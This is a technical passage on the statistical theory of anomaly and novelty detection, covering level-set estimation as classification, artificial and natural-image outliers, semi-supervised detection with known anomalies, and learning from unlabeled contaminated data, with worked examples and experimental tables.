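$$E(A) = P_{\text{in}}(A) - \rho\,\mu(A) = 1 - (1+\rho)R(A).$$

In the example, the best excess mass is $15/16 - 3/8 = 9/16$, which equals $1 - \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{7}{24}$. Choosing the set with the largest excess mass on a sample is therefore empirical risk minimization. According to Steinwart and colleagues, nobody had noticed this before, and earlier papers had used excess mass to build estimates but not to score them.

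### A support vector machine for level sets

Once detection is a classification problem, ordinary classifiers apply. Steinwart and colleagues chose a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a smooth function $g$ and an offset $b$ such that $g + b$ is positive on one class and negative on the other. With ID samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and background draws $z_1, \dots, z_m$, theirs minimizes

$$\lambda\|g\|^2 + \frac{1}{(1+\rho)n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0, 1 - g(x_i) - b\} + \frac{\rho}{(1+\rho)m}\sum_{j=1}^m \max\{0, 1 + g(z_j) + b\}.$$

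The first term penalizes complicated functions, and the other two replace the 0-1 loss with the hinge loss, which is easier to minimize. Apart from the class weights, this is a standard SVM, so existing software can train it.

They prove that the method is universally consistent. The proof assumes that inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, that $m = n$, and that the kernel, which determines the available functions $g$, is rich enough to approximate every continuous function. If $\lambda$ shrinks to zero slowly enough, for example like $n^{-1/4}$, the risk converges in probability to the Bayes risk for every $P_{\text{in}}$ with a density relative to $\mu$. The level-set error then also converges to zero, by the equivalence theorem. They expect a similar analysis to work for many other classifiers. A user could also add real anomalies to the artificial ones.

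Consistency is weaker than the learnability in the earlier sections. It provides no sample size that works for every $P_{\text{in}}$, and the learner can't determine when its sample is large enough. A convergence rate requires further assumptions. An earlier conference paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel), proves a rate that depends on $q$ and on how quickly $h$ approaches $\rho$ near the boundary of the level set. If $h$ crosses $\rho$ at a steady slope along a smooth boundary and $\mu$ is uniform, the bound on the excess risk shrinks roughly like $n^{-0.42}$ in one dimension and like $n^{-1/7}$ in ten. Halving the bound then takes about 5 times as much data in one dimension and 128 times as much in ten. These are upper bounds, so the SVM may learn faster.

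The journal paper tests the method on two synthetic problems and one real one. In the first synthetic problem, each of ten features is the average of two to five uniform random numbers, so the ID data are roughly Gaussian. The second adds 1 to the last feature half the time, which splits the data into two clusters. The real data are twelve hourly statistics of one computer's outgoing network traffic over 16 months, such as the number of sessions and the average bytes per packet. In all three problems, the background distribution is uniform on a box.

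| | Synthetic problems | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ID samples (training, validation, test) | 1,000, 500, 100,000 | 4,000, 2,000, 5,664 |
| Background draws (training, validation, test) | 2,000, 2,000, 100,000 | 10,000, 100,000, 100,000 |
| Range of ρ | 0.01 to 100 | 0.005 to 50 |

Steinwart and colleagues compared their SVM with a single Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians, and the one-class SVM, a standard method that trains on ID data alone. On the synthetic problems, the Gaussian methods that matched the data did best, and their SVM came next at most values of $\rho$. The one-class SVM was clearly worse at small $\rho$, especially with two clusters. On network traffic, their SVM and the mixture of Gaussians had nearly identical risks, much lower than those of the single Gaussian and the one-class SVM at almost every $\rho$.

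Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-class SVM, which isn't designed around a background distribution. A larger limitation is that the risk in all three experiments measures separation from uniform noise. The network test contains no labeled intrusions, so its results don't show how many real attacks the detector would catch.

### What the choice of background settles

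Overlap between ID data and outliers doesn't prevent learning here, because the target is a level set of $P_{\text{in}}$ relative to $\mu$ and doesn't depend on what the real outliers are or how common they are. In the earlier example, ID data is uniform on $[0,1]$ and outliers are uniform on $[0.8, 1.8]$. If $\mu$ is uniform on $[0,2]$, then $h$ is 2 on $[0,1]$ and 0 above it, so for every $\rho$ below 2 the detector should accept all of $[0,1]$, including the overlap. When outliers are common enough, flagging the overlap would have a lower risk, so a learner can reach this target without having the best detector for the test stream.

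Together, $\mu$ and $\rho$ define what an anomaly is, and a different choice can change which inputs are flagged. Suppose again that the ID density on $[0,1]$ is $2x$, and set $\rho = 1$. With a uniform background, the detector flags inputs up to 1/2. If the background has density $3x^2$ instead, the relative density is $2/(3x)$, and the detector flags inputs from 2/3 upward. Whether a background is uniform also depends on the scale used to measure the inputs. The square of an input from this ID distribution is uniform on $[0,1]$, so on that scale, with a uniform background, no input is more anomalous than any other. Many popular methods assume a uniform background without stating it. Steinwart and colleagues' method allows other backgrounds, which they consider an advantage, particularly for categorical data.

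They also consider the case where real anomalies exist independently of the definition. Suppose the training data are unlabeled and a fraction $\pi$ of them are outliers. If $\mu$ equals $P_{\text{out}}$, the density of the training data relative to $\mu$ is $\pi + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. This exceeds $2\pi$ exactly where an input is more likely to be ID than an outlier, so $\rho = 2\pi$ gives the best classifier for the mixture. With 10% contamination, for example, $\rho$ should be 0.2. But the user has to guess both $P_{\text{out}}$ and $\pi$, and with a bad guess, a detector can solve the level-set problem almost perfectly and still classify the real outliers badly.

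Some protection remains if the real outliers are spread out. If $P_{\text{out}}$ has a density of at most $B$ relative to $\mu$, integrating that density over the accepted set gives $\text{Miss}(A) \le B\,\mu(A)$. This is the earlier covering bound with $\mu$ in place of $P_{\text{aux}}$. The user now chooses the background, though, and can measure $\mu(A)$ after training. If a detector accepts 0.1% of the box and $B = 50$, it misses at most 5% of outliers.

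The bound quantifies the assumption that anomalies are not concentrated. If the outliers are confined to a region of background probability $v$, then $B \ge 1/v$, so the bound can be below 100% only if $v$ is larger than $\mu(A)$, the background probability of the region the detector accepts. For the outliers on $[0.8, 1.8]$, $B = 2$ and $\mu(A) = 1/2$, so the bound is a useless 100%, while the true miss rate is 20%. If the background is uniform and an attacker sends the same packet every time, no finite $B$ exists.

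### Uniform noise in many dimensions

A uniform background becomes much less useful as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the ID data are uniform on a cube of side 0.5 in the middle of the box $[0,1]^d$, and a detector accepts too large a cube, with side 0.9. In two dimensions, the detector accepts 81% of the background, and its excess risk with $\rho = 1$ is 28%. In 100 dimensions, it accepts only 0.0027% of the background, or about 27 of every million artificial points, and its excess risk is about 0.001%.

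CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, one for each color value of each pixel, so the expected number is about $10^{-135}$. The training data then provide no basis for preferring the tight cube to the loose one. The theorem still holds, since the careless detector has almost no excess risk and almost no level-set error. But neither score measures anything a user cares about here, because nearly all uniform noise is easy to tell from ID data, unlike real outliers.

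*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) notes that classifying against uniform points is consistent but quickly becomes ineffective in higher dimensions. It lists remedies such as sampling artificial points near the ID data.

Results from density models for images suggest that a uniform background may also rank inputs badly. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags low-likelihood inputs would then accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 images. The cause may be errors in the models' estimates rather than the true density itself. Training with auxiliary outliers reduced the problem.

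### Natural images as the background

Steinwart and colleagues' method needs only draws from $\mu$, not a formula for it, so a large collection of photographs can serve as the background. The classifier learns how common an image is among the ID data relative to the collection. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Franks and colleagues, 2020) makes the volume argument against uniform noise and tests whether it also applies to natural images. In its experiments, each class of a dataset serves in turn as the ID data, and the other classes are the test outliers. For CIFAR-10 the auxiliary outliers again come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and each training batch contains 128 ID images and 128 outliers, so $\rho = 1$.

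The table gives the mean AUC. The CIFAR-10 figures are from this work, and the ImageNet-30 figures, which cover 30 classes of larger photographs, are from the 2022 follow-up *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. Deep SVDD trains a network to map all ID images close to one point. The hypersphere classifier does the same but also pushes outliers away from that point. The transformation method trains a network to recognize how an image has been rotated or shifted and flags images for which its predictions have low confidence.

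| Method | Auxiliary outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Transformation method | None | 90.1% | 84.8% |
| Transformation method | Natural images | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Hypersphere classifier | Natural images | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary binary classifier | Natural images | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The ordinary classifier did best on both, without any components designed to detect anomalies. These figures compare using natural images as outliers with using no outliers, so they don't measure how much worse noise would do.

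The classifier needed very few outlier images. Ruff and colleagues found that with 128 it was competitive with the best methods trained only on CIFAR-10 ID data. On ImageNet, 64 were enough to beat every earlier method they considered, though the follow-up included a stronger competitor and put the number at about 256. Training a classifier to tell automobiles from beavers also produced a competitive automobile detector, though no beavers appeared in the test. The covering bound can't explain that result, since beavers don't cover ships or frogs, so it must come from how the network generalizes.

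Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph contains features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, and that each feature is an example of something anomalous. To support this, they blurred the outlier images to remove fine detail. Even slight blurring greatly reduced the classifier's AUC on ImageNet, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier outperformed it. On handwritten digits, which have little structure at different scales, the hypersphere classifier was better at every degree of blurring.

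The choice of images matters most when there are few of them. The follow-up used an evolutionary search to find the single most and least helpful outlier image for each class. With the best image, the hypersphere classifier reached an AUC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10 and 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes, compared with 69.9% and 75.5% for the ordinary classifier. With the worst image, the hypersphere classifier fell to 43.3% on CIFAR-10, below chance. The search used the test AUC, so these figures show the range of possible results rather than the performance a user should expect.

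The follow-up also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Given the name of the ID class but no training images from the task, CLIP reached an AUC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning it with ID data and auxiliary outliers raised this to 99.6%. On handwritten digits, the same fine-tuning raised the AUC from 59.0% to 96.0%. CLIP's pretraining data may have included the kinds of objects used as anomalies in these tests, although its developers found that removing overlapping images made little difference on average.

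Natural images help little as outliers on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects. With all of the ImageNet-22K outliers, the hypersphere classifier scored around 70% and the ordinary classifier 66%, while a method built on pretrained features reached about 99%. Random photographs almost never resemble a screw, so sound and scratched screws are both far more common in the ID data than in the background, and no level set with a reasonable $\rho$ separates them. Several of the strongest methods on this dataset instead train on synthetic defects, which put the background close to the normal parts.

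## Combining known anomalies with artificial ones

A hospital or network operator often has a few labeled anomalies, but too few to represent everything that can go wrong. It can train on these together with artificial anomalies drawn from a uniform background, as Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. They call this setting semi-supervised and say theirs is the first mathematical formulation of it.

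The learner has $n$ ID samples, $m$ known anomalies and $n'$ draws from a background distribution $\mu$. Let $h_+$ be the density of the ID data relative to $\mu$, and $h_-$ that of the known anomalies. A share $s$ of the training weight goes to the ID data and the rest to the anomalies. Within the anomaly class, known anomalies get a share $\tilde{s}$ and artificial ones get $1-\tilde{s}$. Since $\mu$ has density 1 relative to itself, the density of the whole anomaly class is

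$$\tilde{s}\,h_-(x) + (1-\tilde{s}).$$

The best detector for this mixture accepts $x$ when

$$h_+(x) > \rho\,\big(\tilde{s}\,h_-(x) + 1 - \tilde{s}\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

When $\tilde{s} = 0$, the known anomalies have no effect and the rule becomes $h_+(x) > \rho$, which is the level-set problem for ID data and a background. When $\tilde{s} = 1$, the problem is ordinary classification of ID data against known anomalies.

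### Where both samples are rare

A detector trained only on known anomalies compares an input's density among ID data with its density among the known anomalies, regardless of how small both are. It therefore accepts an input that is very unusual among ID data if it is even more unusual among the known anomalies.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with blood pressure. In a version with invented numbers, healthy readings are normally distributed with mean 120 and standard deviation 10, and the known anomalies are high readings, normally distributed with mean 150 and the same standard deviation. If the two groups are weighted equally, the best detector accepts every reading below 135. A reading of 70 is five standard deviations below the healthy mean, but it is about 300 million times as likely under the healthy distribution as under the known anomalies, so the detector accepts it with near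 certainty.

The table compares this detector with two that also use artificial anomalies, drawn uniformly between 40 and 240. All three have $\rho = 1$. The last column is for low readings with mean 80 and standard deviation 10, an anomaly type absent from training.

| Anomalies in training | Accepted readings | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, high readings | Miss rate, low readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
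| Known only ($\tilde{s} = 1$) | Below 135 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 100% |
| Half known, half artificial | 96.5 to 136.4 | 6.0% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Artificial only ($\tilde{s} = 0$) | 99.6 to 140.4 | 4.2% | 16.8% | 2.5% |

Artificial anomalies keep the detector's threshold on $h_+$ from falling below $\rho(1-\tilde{s})$. The detector therefore flags any input where $h_+$ is at most this value, even if no known anomaly resembles it. Known anomalies raise the threshold where they occur, so the mixed detector catches more high readings than the one trained on artificial anomalies alone.

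But the mixed detector misses twice as many low readings as the one without known anomalies, because shifting half of the anomaly weight to known anomalies halves the floor. Raising $\rho$ to 2 restores the floor and returns the miss rate on low readings to 2.5%. It also lowers the miss rate on high readings to 5.2%, but it raises the false-alarm rate to 10.6%.

### Classes that touch without overlapping

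The second problem concerns the proof that a neural network can learn the detector. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a training input at $x$ is ID, under the chosen weights:

$$\eta(x) = \frac{h_+(x)}{h_+(x) + \rho\,(\tilde{s}\,h_-(x) + 1 - \tilde{s})}.$$

The best detector accepts $x$ when $\eta(x) > 1/2$. One way to prove that networks learn this detector is to show that some network approximates $\eta$ closely everywhere, which requires $\eta$ to be smooth.

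Suppose inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and $\mu$ is uniform. The ID density is $8(1/2 - x)$ below 1/2, the density of known anomalies is $8(x - 1/2)$ above 1/2, and each is zero elsewhere. Both densities are continuous, but with $\tilde{s} = 1$, $\eta$ jumps from 1 to 0 at the point where the classes meet. A standard network computes a continuous function, so however large the network is, its error must be about 1/2 or more somewhere near the jump.

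With artificial anomalies, the denominator of $\eta$ never falls below $\rho(1-\tilde{s})$, so $\eta$ is continuous if the two densities are. In the example with $\rho = 1$ and $\tilde{s} = 1/2$, $\eta$ falls gradually to zero as $x$ approaches 1/2 from below. The slope at 1/2 has size $8/(1-\tilde{s})$, which is 16 here but 800 if only 1% of the anomaly weight is artificial.

This repair moves the boundary from 1/2 to 7/16, so the best detector now flags 1.6% of the ID data, although a perfect detector for the two real classes exists. The jump didn't prevent correct classification, because a network that outputs $1/2 - x$ has the correct sign on both sides, even though it approximates $\eta$ badly. In this example, the artificial anomalies help the proof and protect against other kinds of anomalies, but they don't make the two real classes easier to separate.

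They also can't remove every jump. If the ID data are uniform on $[0, 1/2]$, the ID density itself jumps at 1/2, and so does $\eta$ for every $\tilde{s}$.

### How fast a neural network learns

The result for the combined sample builds on earlier work by the same group. In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) studied ReLU networks trained only on ID data and artificial anomalies. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. They chose the network with the lowest weighted hinge loss, the same loss that Steinwart and colleagues used for their support vector machine.

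Their bound depends on the number of input dimensions $d$, the noise exponent $q$ (higher when less of the data lies close to the decision boundary), and the smoothness $\beta$ of the ID density. (They write $\alpha$ for the smoothness.) With $\beta = 1$, the density can change at most in proportion to the distance between two inputs. Higher values require well-behaved derivatives as well. If $n^* = \min\{n, n'\}$ is the size of the smaller sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained detector $\hat{f}$ satisfies

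$$R(\hat{f}) - R^* \le C\,\log\frac{4}{\delta}\left(\frac{(\log n^*)^3\,\log\max\{n, n'\}}{n^*}\right)^{\frac{\beta(q+1)}{d+\beta(q+2)}}.$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $n$, $n'$ or $\delta$. The network's size must grow with the sample at a prescribed rate, and every weight must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The level-set error also converges, but the numerator of its exponent has $q$ instead of $q+1$.

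The table gives the exponent for $q = 1$ and how many times as much data it takes to halve the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last row uses the number of dimensions in one of the paper's network-traffic datasets.

| Dimensions | Exponent, β = 1 | Data to halve the bound | Exponent, β = 10 | Data to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 times | 0.65 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 0.15 | 91 times | 0.50 | 4 times |
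| 119 | 0.016 | $2 \times 10^{18}$ times | 0.13 | 175 times |

A very smooth density or a high noise exponent offsets much of the slowdown caused by many dimensions. As $q$ grows, the exponent in the convergence rate approaches 1 in any dimension.

Zhou and colleagues call the rate optimal because it matches, up to logarithmic factors, a general lower bound for classification. That bound covers problems where training inputs can be arbitrarily rare in some regions. Sampling from a uniform background prevents this, and classification theory has faster rates for problems without such regions, with exponent $\beta(q+1)/(d+2\beta)$. Other learners may therefore do somewhat better, though with $\beta = q = 1$ in ten dimensions the exponent only rises from 0.15 to 0.17.

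The theorem also has a condition on network size that real datasets don't meet. A quantity that sets the network's width must be at least $e^d$ but can't exceed the sample size, so in 119 dimensions the theorem needs more than $10^{51}$ samples. Even in ten dimensions with $\beta = q = 1$, it needs about 200 billion. The theorem shows how the error behaves in the limit, but gives no guarantee at the sample sizes in the experiments.

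### Three samples instead of two

Lau and colleagues prove that neural network classifiers also converge at an optimal rate when the training data include known anomalies. They describe this as the first theoretical result for semi-supervised anomaly detection.

Part of the difficulty is that the combined sample is not independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). In an i.i.d. sample from the mixture, the type of each point (ID, known anomaly or artificial anomaly) would be drawn at random. Here the learner fixes three sample sizes and draws each sample from its own distribution, so the points are independent but not identically distributed. Zhou and colleagues already faced this with two samples and derived new concentration inequalities, which bound how far sample averages stray from their means.

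For a finite class of detectors, Hoeffding's inequality is enough, because it requires only independence. The earlier bound for training on outliers from the test distribution then applies with

$$V = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{(1-s)^2\,\tilde{s}^2}{m} + \frac{(1-s)^2(1-\tilde{s})^2}{n'}.$$

A small sample of known anomalies weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 detectors, $\delta = 0.01$, $s = \tilde{s} = 1/2$, 10,000 ID samples, 10,000 artificial anomalies and only 100 known ones, the bound on the excess risk is 12.7 percentage points. Raising the number of artificial anomalies to a million lowers the bound only to 12.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the known anomalies. Keeping 10,000 artificial anomalies but giving the known ones 10% of the anomaly weight instead of half lowers it to 4.1 points.

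Changing $\tilde{s}$ changes the target, so the lower figure means that the learner gets closer to a detector that gives less weight to known anomalies, not that the second detector is better. For any fixed positive $\tilde{s}$, the excess risk can't generally vanish unless the number of known anomalies also grows. The asymptotic guarantee therefore fits poorly with the situation that motivates the method, where a user has a small collection that may never grow.

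Zhou and colleagues recommend using as many artificial anomalies as ID samples. Fewer would limit the rate through $n^*$, and more would not improve it. The same choice is sensible with three samples, because with $s = 1/2$ and $n' = n$, the artificial anomalies never contribute more to $V$ than the ID data do.

### Experiments with artificial anomalies alone

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on NSL-KDD, a dataset of network connections with four types of attack. They trained on 53,875 normal connections and as many artificial anomalies. The test set has 9,711 normal connections and 12,833 attacks.

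Zhou and colleagues first tried a 27-layer network, which failed to train and did no better than random guessing. They then switched to three layers and a variant of ReLU. As the training set grew, accuracy against uniform noise leveled off, as the theorem predicts. But accuracy fell on two of the four types of real attack, and many attacks received positive scores and were classified as normal. They suggest that the network may have learned what makes data realistic, which separates normal traffic from uniform noise but not from attacks. They then raised the threshold until 5% of normal validation data triggered false alarms. With this change, accuracy on all four types of attack improved with more data.

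They also varied the number of artificial anomalies. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is higher when the detector ranks attacks above normal traffic. Random guessing scores the share of attacks in the test. (The printed table swaps the headings of the last two columns.)

| Artificial anomalies per ID sample | Denial of service | Probing | Privilege escalation | Remote access |
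|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.937 | 0.028 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.379 |
| 5 | 0.889 | 0.920 | 0.020 | 0.362 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.825 | 0.014 | 0.332 |
| 30 | 0.799 | 0.733 | 0.013 | 0.280 |
| Random guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.218 |

Equal numbers worked best, as they advised. But the theorem doesn't explain why using 30 times as many artificial anomalies did so much worse, since the larger sample size enters the bound only through a logarithm. Unweighted training might explain it, because more artificial anomalies would then mean a higher $\rho$.

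How the artificial anomalies were sampled also mattered. When they could take fractional values in categorical fields, such as the connection protocol, the AUPR fell from 0.937 to 0.811 for probing but rose from 0.389 to 0.442 for remote access.

Other methods that used no labeled attacks sometimes did better. Isolation Forest, which flags inputs that can be separated from the rest of the data with few random splits, reached 0.942 on denial of service, and Deep SVDD reached 0.515 on remote access. On Kitsune, a second collection of network traffic, the group's network had the highest AUPR on three of seven attacks. One was fuzzing, where it scored 0.582 while every other method was close to or below the 0.348 of random guessing. On operating-system scans, it scored 0.497, while a support vector machine trained with artificial anomalies scored 0.744.

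### Experiments with known anomalies added

Lau and colleagues tested the combined method on five benchmarks, which include NSL-KDD, the manufacturing images of MVTec-AD, and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests to language models. On NSL-KDD, one type of attack is known in training and the others are not. (The text names remote access as the known type, but the tables name privilege escalation.)

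The main experiment compares a network trained on ID data and known anomalies with one also trained on artificial anomalies. Lau and colleagues report consistent gains across the five benchmarks from adding the artificial ones. Other classification-based methods that their theorem doesn't cover also improve. These results support the advice to add artificial anomalies even when real ones are available. They support the theorem less strongly, because the gains in methods it doesn't cover must have another explanation, which may also account for part of the gain in the networks it does cover.

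The gains are somewhat surprising, because uniform draws leave almost all of the space empty in a 119-dimensional box like NSL-KDD's. The network can learn about the empty regions only by generalizing.

Artificial anomalies don't have to be uniform. *NNG-Mix* (2023) generates them from the labeled anomalies and a large volume of unlabeled data, which can make them more realistic than uniform noise. But if they leave a region empty, the floor on the ID density disappears there, and the problem of rare regions can return.

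### Anomaly types absent from training

The theorem guarantees that the detector approaches the best one for the assumed mixture of known and uniform anomalies. This guarantee covers new anomalies only if they follow the same mixture. If a faulty gauge always shows 120, its readings look like those of a healthy patient, and the ideal detector for the mixture accepts them all. More training data from the same three sources would only make the learned detector more likely to accept them too.

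For anomalies that are spread out, the risk does give some protection. Accepting the background adds $(1-s)(1-\tilde{s})\,\mu(A)$ to the risk, where $A$ is the set of accepted inputs. If a new anomaly type has a density of at most $B$ relative to $\mu$, the covering bound therefore gives

$$\text{Miss}_{\text{new}}(A) \le B\,\mu(A) \le \frac{B\,R(A)}{(1-s)(1-\tilde{s})}.$$

With $s = \tilde{s} = 1/2$, a risk of 1% and $B = 5$, the detector misses at most 20% of the new anomalies. The bound grows without limit as $\tilde{s}$ approaches 1, the case where the learner trains only on known anomalies.

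The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the blood-pressure example, the low readings have $B \approx 8$ and the mixed detector accepts 20% of the background, so the bound exceeds 100%. The detector misses only 5% of the low readings, because they lie where healthy readings are rare. A user who knew that new anomalies would lie in such places could expect good detection, but could not confirm it from the known anomalies or the artificial ones.

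## In-distribution samples plus an unlabeled mixture

A network operator without a single labeled attack usually still has months of recorded traffic, and some of it probably contains attacks. The learner then has $n$ samples from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $m$ unlabeled samples from the mixture

$$P_X = (1-\pi)P_{\text{in}} + \pi P_{\text{out}},$$

and it knows neither the contamination $\pi$ nor $P_{\text{out}}$. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, showed that these two samples are enough to learn the best detector at a fixed false-alarm rate. A year later, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, extended the result to restricted hypothesis classes and tested it on 18 datasets. (Unlike in Lau and colleagues' semi-supervised setting, no outlier here has a label.)

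### Treating the mixture as the second class

Suppose the distributions have densities $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_X$. Dividing the mixture by $p_{\text{in}}$ gives

$$\frac{p_X(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

If $\pi > 0$, $p_X/p_{\text{in}}$ increases with $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, down to a cutoff where the false-alarm rate reaches the ceiling $c$. The false-alarm rate depends only on $P_{\text{in}}$, so ranking by $p_X/p_{\text{in}}$ and stopping at the same false-alarm rate gives the same detector. The learner has samples from both $P_X$ and $P_{\text{in}}$, so without knowing $\pi$ it can train a Neyman–Pearson classifier to separate the ID sample from the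 unlabeled one, treating every unlabeled input as an outlier.

For example, let $P_{\text{in}}$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let $P_{\text{out}}$ have density $2x$, and let $\pi = 0.1$. The target ratio is $2x$, and the ratio the learner can estimate is $0.9 + 0.2x$. Both increase with $x$, so with $c = 5\%$ both lead to flagging everything above 0.95. This catches $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of outliers, the most any detector with the same false-alarm rate can catch.

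ID samples alone would give no reason to choose this region, because the ID density is flat. Flagging everything below 0.05 has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 0.25% of outliers. The unlabeled sample distinguishes the two regions. Of 10,000 unlabeled inputs, about 548 lie above 0.95 and 453 below 0.05, whereas 10,000 ID inputs would include about 500 in each region. The outliers produce a surplus above 0.95 even though a single outlier at 0.97 looks like an ID input.

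Multiple testing in statistics is a version of this problem. When a biologist tests thousands of genes for a difference between two conditions, the p-values of unaffected genes are uniform on $[0,1]$, and those of affected genes follow an unknown distribution. Standard procedures flag the smallest p-values, which is optimal only if the density of the affected genes' p-values decreases on $[0,1]$. Blanchard and colleagues' method can learn from the data to flag a different region.

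The reduction needs an extra condition when $H$ is restricted. Suppose $H$ contains a detector with 1% false alarms and 50% misses and another with 5% false alarms and 52% misses. The first has lower error rates of both kinds, but with $\pi = 0.1$ it flags only 5.9% of the mixture, while the second flags 9.3%. A learner with a 5% ceiling on false alarms would therefore choose the second. To rule this out, Blanchard and colleagues assume that some detector in $H$ attains the lowest miss rate with a false-alarm rate of exactly $c$. Randomization can ensure this. If the first detector also flags accepted inputs at random until its false-alarm rate reaches 5%, its miss rate falls to 48% and it flags more of the mixture than the second.

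### The factor 1/π

The share of the mixture that a detector accepts is

$$P_X(h(x)=1) = (1-\pi)\big(1-\text{FA}(h)\big) + \pi\,\text{Miss}(h).$$

If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, subtracting their acceptance rates on the mixture cancels the first term and leaves $\pi$ times the difference in their miss rates. The learner therefore has to divide its error on the mixture by $\pi$ to get its error on outliers. In the example, a detector that flags the interval from 0.85 to 0.90 also has 5% false alarms. It flags 5.375% of the mixture instead of 5.475%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points, but it catches 8.75% of outliers instead of 9.75%, a difference of 1 percentage point.

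A learned detector may also exceed the ceiling slightly. Let $\text{Miss}^*$ and $A^*$ be the lowest miss rate and the lowest acceptance rate on the mixture that detectors in $H$ attain under the ceiling. If $\text{FA}(h) \le c + \varepsilon$, Blanchard and colleagues' general inequality is

$$\text{Miss}(h) - \text{Miss}^* \le \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(P_X(h(x)=1) - A^* + (1-\pi)\varepsilon\Big).$$

The last term accounts for extra false alarms, which lower the acceptance rate on the mixture without catching any outliers. At $\pi = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms can hide 0.9 points of additional misses.

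The finite-sample theorem combines this inequality with known bounds for Neyman–Pearson classification. Among detectors whose false-alarm rate on the ID sample is at most $c$ plus a small margin, the learner picks the one that flags the most unlabeled inputs. For a class of VC dimension $d$, let $e_k = \sqrt{(d\ln k + \ln(1/\delta))/k}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen detector $\hat{h}$ satisfies

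$$\text{FA}(\hat{h}) \le c + C e_n, \qquad \text{Miss}(\hat{h}) \le \text{Miss}^* + \frac{C}{\pi}(e_n + e_m)$$

for some constant $C$. (The printed theorem bounds the false-alarm rate by the size of the unlabeled sample, evidently a slip, since the learner estimates that rate from the ID sample.) If $H$ grows with the sample at a suitable rate, the detector approaches the best one possible for every $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$, as long as $\pi > 0$.

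For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives an explicit bound on the excess miss rate. The table shows this bound for 1,000 detectors, with randomization allowed and $\delta = 0.01$.

| Contamination π | 10,000 samples of each kind | 1,000,000 samples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.1 | 96.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 0.01 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

When $\pi$ is ten times smaller, achieving the same bound requires roughly a hundred times as much data. A million unlabeled inputs at $\pi = 0.1$ contain about 100,000 outliers. If these outliers were labeled, the bound would be 1.6 points instead of 9.7.

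Blanchard and colleagues also bound the error in precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. This bound divides the constant by the share of the mixture that the best detector flags. That share can't be much below $c$, so a small $\pi$ loosens the bound less. The precision itself may still be low. In the example, the best detector flags 5.475% of the mixture, and only 18% of the flagged inputs are outliers.

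### Overlap and the choice of criterion

The ID data and outliers in the example overlap over the whole interval, with a shared mass of 0.75. Overlap ruled out learning earlier, when the goal was to minimize the risk at an unknown outlier share. The Neyman–Pearson criterion doesn't involve that share, so the learner only has to determine which inputs to flag. It can do this with the unlabeled sample, because the outliers there come from the same distribution as the ones the detector has to catch. For example, if the ID data lie on two points and all the outliers lie on one of them, that point is more frequent in the unlabeled sample than in the ID sample.

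If the goal is to minimize risk, the same data can be useless. An unlabeled sample with density $0.9 + 0.2x$ could contain 10% outliers with density $2x$, or it could consist entirely of outliers with density $0.9 + 0.2x$. If the test stream has the same distribution, the lowest-risk detector accepts everything in the first case and flags everything in the second. The Neyman–Pearson detector flags inputs above 0.95 in both cases. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove that in the agnostic case a learner can't generally approach the lowest risk in its class without knowing the class proportions or making further assumptions. Irreducibility is one such assumption. It rules out the second explanation here and makes $\pi$ identifiable.

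### Comparison with detectors that use ID samples only

A detector trained on ID samples alone usually flags inputs where $p_{\text{in}}$ is low. Scott and Blanchard point out that this amounts to ranking inputs by $1/p_{\text{in}}$, which is optimal if $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant wherever ID data occur. Such a detector can do arbitrarily badly when outliers are concentrated where ID data are common. When an unlabeled mixture sample is also available, it replaces the background in Steinwart and colleagues' method, so the user doesn't have to guess where the outliers are.

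In ordinary classification with labels from both classes, unlabeled data improve the guarantees only slightly, if at all. Blanchard and colleagues argue that unlabeled data are essential for consistency in novelty detection.

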